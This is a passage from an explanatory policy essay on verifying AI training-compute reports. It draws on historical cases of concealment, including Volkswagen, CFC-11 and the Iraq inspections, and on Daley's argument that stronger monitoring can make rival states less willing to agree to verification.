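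Sometimes documents are enough from the start, because different organisations hold them. C4ADS found restricted chips in Chinese universities' procurement records, for example, and the reported prices of Rafael's haddock might also have been enough. Whether documents suffice depends on whether the reporter could have changed every one that bears on the claim. A developer that rents its chips does not control the cloud provider's bill, so a verifier may be able to disprove a false number of chip-hours without measuring anything.

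### What training leaves behind

The measurements used to catch North Korea and detect the CFC-11 emissions worked because physical processes left lasting traces. Plutonium's composition shows when it was separated, and CFC-11 stays in the air for decades. Training leaves no isotope or gas of its own. The example run turns about 10 GWh of electricity into heat, but the heat disperses within hours and can't be measured afterwards. An inspector who arrives a year later would need power readings taken during the run.

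After training, the remaining evidence is mainly paperwork and the finished model. Bills can last for years, and a provider or a utility may hold them. The model lasts too, but its parameters contain no equivalent of the americium that dates plutonium, and they don't show how many tokens the training used. A full series of copies saved during training comes closer to showing both, but the developer holds them and may have deleted most of them to save storage.

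Compute is also harder to classify than fish or gases. An inspector at the dock can tell a dab from a haddock, and a chemist can tell CFC-11 from a permitted gas, but no measurement of an AI chip can show whether the answers it generates will go to customers or be used in reinforcement learning.

But training is easier to verify in some ways. It needs expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, a lot of electricity and usually a large building. Fishing boats and foam factories are much more numerous, and neither depends on such a concentrated supply chain. The best time to collect evidence about a training run is therefore before and during it.

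### The cases that nobody discovered

The seven cases can't show how often concealment succeeds, because the table includes only concealment that was exposed. Statistics on corporate fraud have the same problem. This selection also affects the pattern in the table. If outside measurements expose false reports more often than ordinary audits do, many of the exposed cases will involve outside measurements, whatever methods undetected companies and states are using.

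Luck played a part in several discoveries. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia researchers, wrote that "serendipity played a major role" in the Volkswagen case. If the ICCT had chosen three other diesel cars, the software might have stayed secret for longer. During the inquiry, EPA also found unexpectedly that some of the group's petrol cars changed gear differently during fuel-economy tests. Other discoveries followed Rafael's decision to sell his company, Iraq's defeat in a war, and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

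A low number of known cases is equally hard to interpret. Before the EPA acted against Hyundai and Kia, it had made manufacturers lower the fuel-economy figures of only two models since 2000, according to Gardner Web's *U.S. Catches Hyundai, Kia Overstating U.S. Mileage Claims*. Carmakers may have been honest, or the EPA may have checked too few cars. The absence of known false compute reports is even weaker evidence of honesty, because regulators have only just begun to ask for the figures.

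Even among the cases that came to light, the median time to exposure is about five years. The example run lasts 30 days. If compute reports took as long to disprove, the model would probably be obsolete before anyone knew it should have had extra safeguards.

### When better verification makes agreement harder

A government can require a company to accept more monitoring, but states have to consent to monitoring by their rivals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that stronger verification can make states less willing to consent. Daley considers a demanding case, in which the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it.

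To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor may want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival state can use the same facts to learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power and where its weaknesses are. A state that fears this will restrict access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because AI systems that are good at spotting hidden runs are also good at extracting secrets from data that looks harmless.

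Even a very narrow report can reveal roughly how fast a cluster runs. Suppose a monitor is told once a week whether the example run has passed 10^25 FLOP, and nothing else. On the hardware-based count, the run passes that threshold on day 29, so the answer is no on day 28 and yes on day 35. A rival that knew the starting date could work out that the cluster averaged between 2.9 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day up to the crossing, bounds only 25% apart.

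Daley's concern has some historical support. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The inspections in Iraq are a more direct example, which Daley doesn't use. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had exploited the UN's presence to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A state asked to open its data centres could reasonably cite that case. The air measurements that traced CFC-11 to China required no access to a Chinese factory, so the dilemma is most serious for inspections and logs.

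How sharp it is also depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on it to compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell from civilian buildings, with biological equipment, which may be making beer, vaccines or weapons. He puts AI clusters in between, because they are large enough to find but one cluster may serve customers, scientists and an intelligence agency in the same week.

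Arms control is an imperfect model for other reasons. Some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, so neither expected to gain much from a small lead. Daley points out that a state that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that both sides want an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further, arguing that AI is a general industrial capability, unsuited to methods designed for counting and capping weapons. That is a good objection to treating a compute total as a measure of national power, but a weaker one to Daley's proposal, which would give warning of large training runs without limiting them.

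Daley suggests designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and letting the inspected state check what the monitor collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile government. Daley also wants both sides to test proposed methods together before they take fixed negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

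Negotiators would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. During the test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was unclear how easily a country could do it unnoticed. Opponents of a compute treaty could make a similar argument about 800 hidden chips, which might perform 10^25 FLOP within a year. Whether that would matter depends on the treaty's purpose. If it is meant to warn each side of a run ten or a hundred times larger, the parties could tolerate missing the small cluster, but they would need to detect the large run before its developer finished training and copied the model.
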